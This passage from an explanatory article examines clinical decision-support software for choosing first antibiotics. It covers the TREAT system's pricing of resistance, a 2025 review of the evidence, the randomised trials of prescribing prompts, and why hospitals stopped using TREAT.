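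The study also shows how far such a price can change the advice for an individual. Paul and Eliakim Raz gave TREAT a forecast of each patient's risk of dying within 30 days from causes other than the infection. An antibiotic can add little life if the patient will soon die of something else, so the calculated benefit of treatment shrinks. In the invented example, a patient with an 80% chance of infection should get the broad drug. If that patient had five weeks to live instead of ten years, the survival gained would be worth only about $185. Even the narrow drug would then have a net loss of $46, and the program would recommend no antibiotic.

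With the forecast, TREAT restricted treatment for 46 of 463 patients (9.9%), and the average resistance cost fell to $284. Infectious disease experts were less willing to withhold treatment. They had some reason, because a calculation that counts only years of life gives no value to relieving a dying patient's fever or breathlessness. In the hospitals studied, doctors gave antibiotics to 89% of the patients who died within 30 days, yet staff said in a survey that such treatment should be as exceptional as an invasive procedure.

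Paul and Eliakim Raz call for a public debate on antibiotics at the end of life. TREAT's original design makes that debate harder because it combines resistance, price and side effects in one total instead of showing the harm to others separately.

### What the 2025 review found

*Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* (Hatton, Quarton and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of software that advises hospital doctors on a patient's first antibiotics. It includes 15 studies of 11 systems, most of which applied rules taken from guidelines. It excludes comparisons between doctors who followed the advice and doctors who didn't, because the two groups' patients probably differ.

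| Outcome with the software | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.76 | 0.57 to 1.01 |
| Prescription follows guidelines | 1.75 | 1.26 to 2.43 |
| Drug covers the bacteria responsible | 1.26 | 0.97 to 1.63 |

Hatton and colleagues rate most of this evidence as poor and judge the TREAT trial to be at high risk of bias. The figure for coverage comes from three studies, two of which tested TREAT, so it is hardly independent support for TREAT. The figure for deaths comes mostly from studies that compared a hospital before and after it installed the software. These comparisons are unreliable because death rates also change for other reasons. In British hospitals, for example, the share of pneumonia patients who died fell from 20.2% in 2009 to 10.4% in 2019.

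The strongest evidence in the review is for software that reduced treatment. Gohil and colleagues randomised 59 American hospitals in two trials, one with 96,451 pneumonia patients and the other with 127,403 patients who had urinary infections. When a doctor was about to prescribe a broader antibiotic than usual, a program estimated the patient's risk of carrying highly resistant bacteria. If the risk was low, it recommended a standard antibiotic. Use of the broader antibiotics fell by 28% for pneumonia and 17% for urinary infections.

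This program gives a fixed warning when a probability crosses a threshold; it doesn't calculate expected utility. Whoever set the threshold decided how much risk to accept to limit resistance. The trials show that a warning can target over-treatment as well as missed disease. They can't show whether calculating expected utility for each patient would have done better, because no ward did this.

### Why TREAT fell out of use

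All four reports of randomised trials in the review concern either TREAT or these prompts, so TREAT is the only system there that both weighed benefits against harms for each patient and went through a randomised trial. Others have not reached that stage. *A Risk-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Patient-Specific Antimicrobial Therapy (iBiogram)* (Müller, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) describes a program, tested on past records, that balances the patient's risk against resistance. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* lists a 2022 study that used past records to derive treatment policies with several competing goals. The 2025 review includes no results from the Utrecht trial of the intensive-care pneumonia system.

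A successful trial would not have been enough to keep such a program in use. Beilinson installed TREAT in its medical departments in 2015, and Rambam, another Israeli hospital, did so in 2017. Leibovici, Paul and colleagues report in *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions* that appropriate treatment rose by 24% to 51%, deaths fell by 12% and doctors used fewer broad-spectrum drugs. But doctors consulted the program less and less until they had almost stopped, and the hospitals discontinued it. It is hard to credit the improvement entirely to TREAT, because the study compared results before and after installation, and many of the later patients' doctors can't have used the program.

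The developers blame the program's poor fit with the working day. Doctors had to enter information in one system and prescribe in another, wait for an answer, and work out the dose themselves. Agard and colleagues similarly say that few Bayesian networks for sepsis have become working tools because hospitals have to connect them to patients' records, test them at several sites and persuade doctors to accept them. They note that these networks are still rarely used to recommend a particular treatment, and that most recent ones only predict who is at risk.

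Doctors may also object to being told what to do. Urologists interviewed for *Optimizing antimicrobial stewardship in urology* wanted software that improved care and saved time, but also wanted to keep their professional autonomy. Doctors are likely to object more to a program that ranks treatments using a hidden penalty for antibiotic resistance than to one that shows a patient's past infections and allergies on a single screen.

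The American prompts avoided most of these obstacles. They appeared inside the system where doctors were already prescribing, required no extra typing and made one simple suggestion. These features may explain their success better than their lack of utilities does. A hospital could use a decision-theoretic calculation to decide when to show the same kind of prompt, interrupting a doctor only when another drug, or no drug, would be clearly better for the patient.
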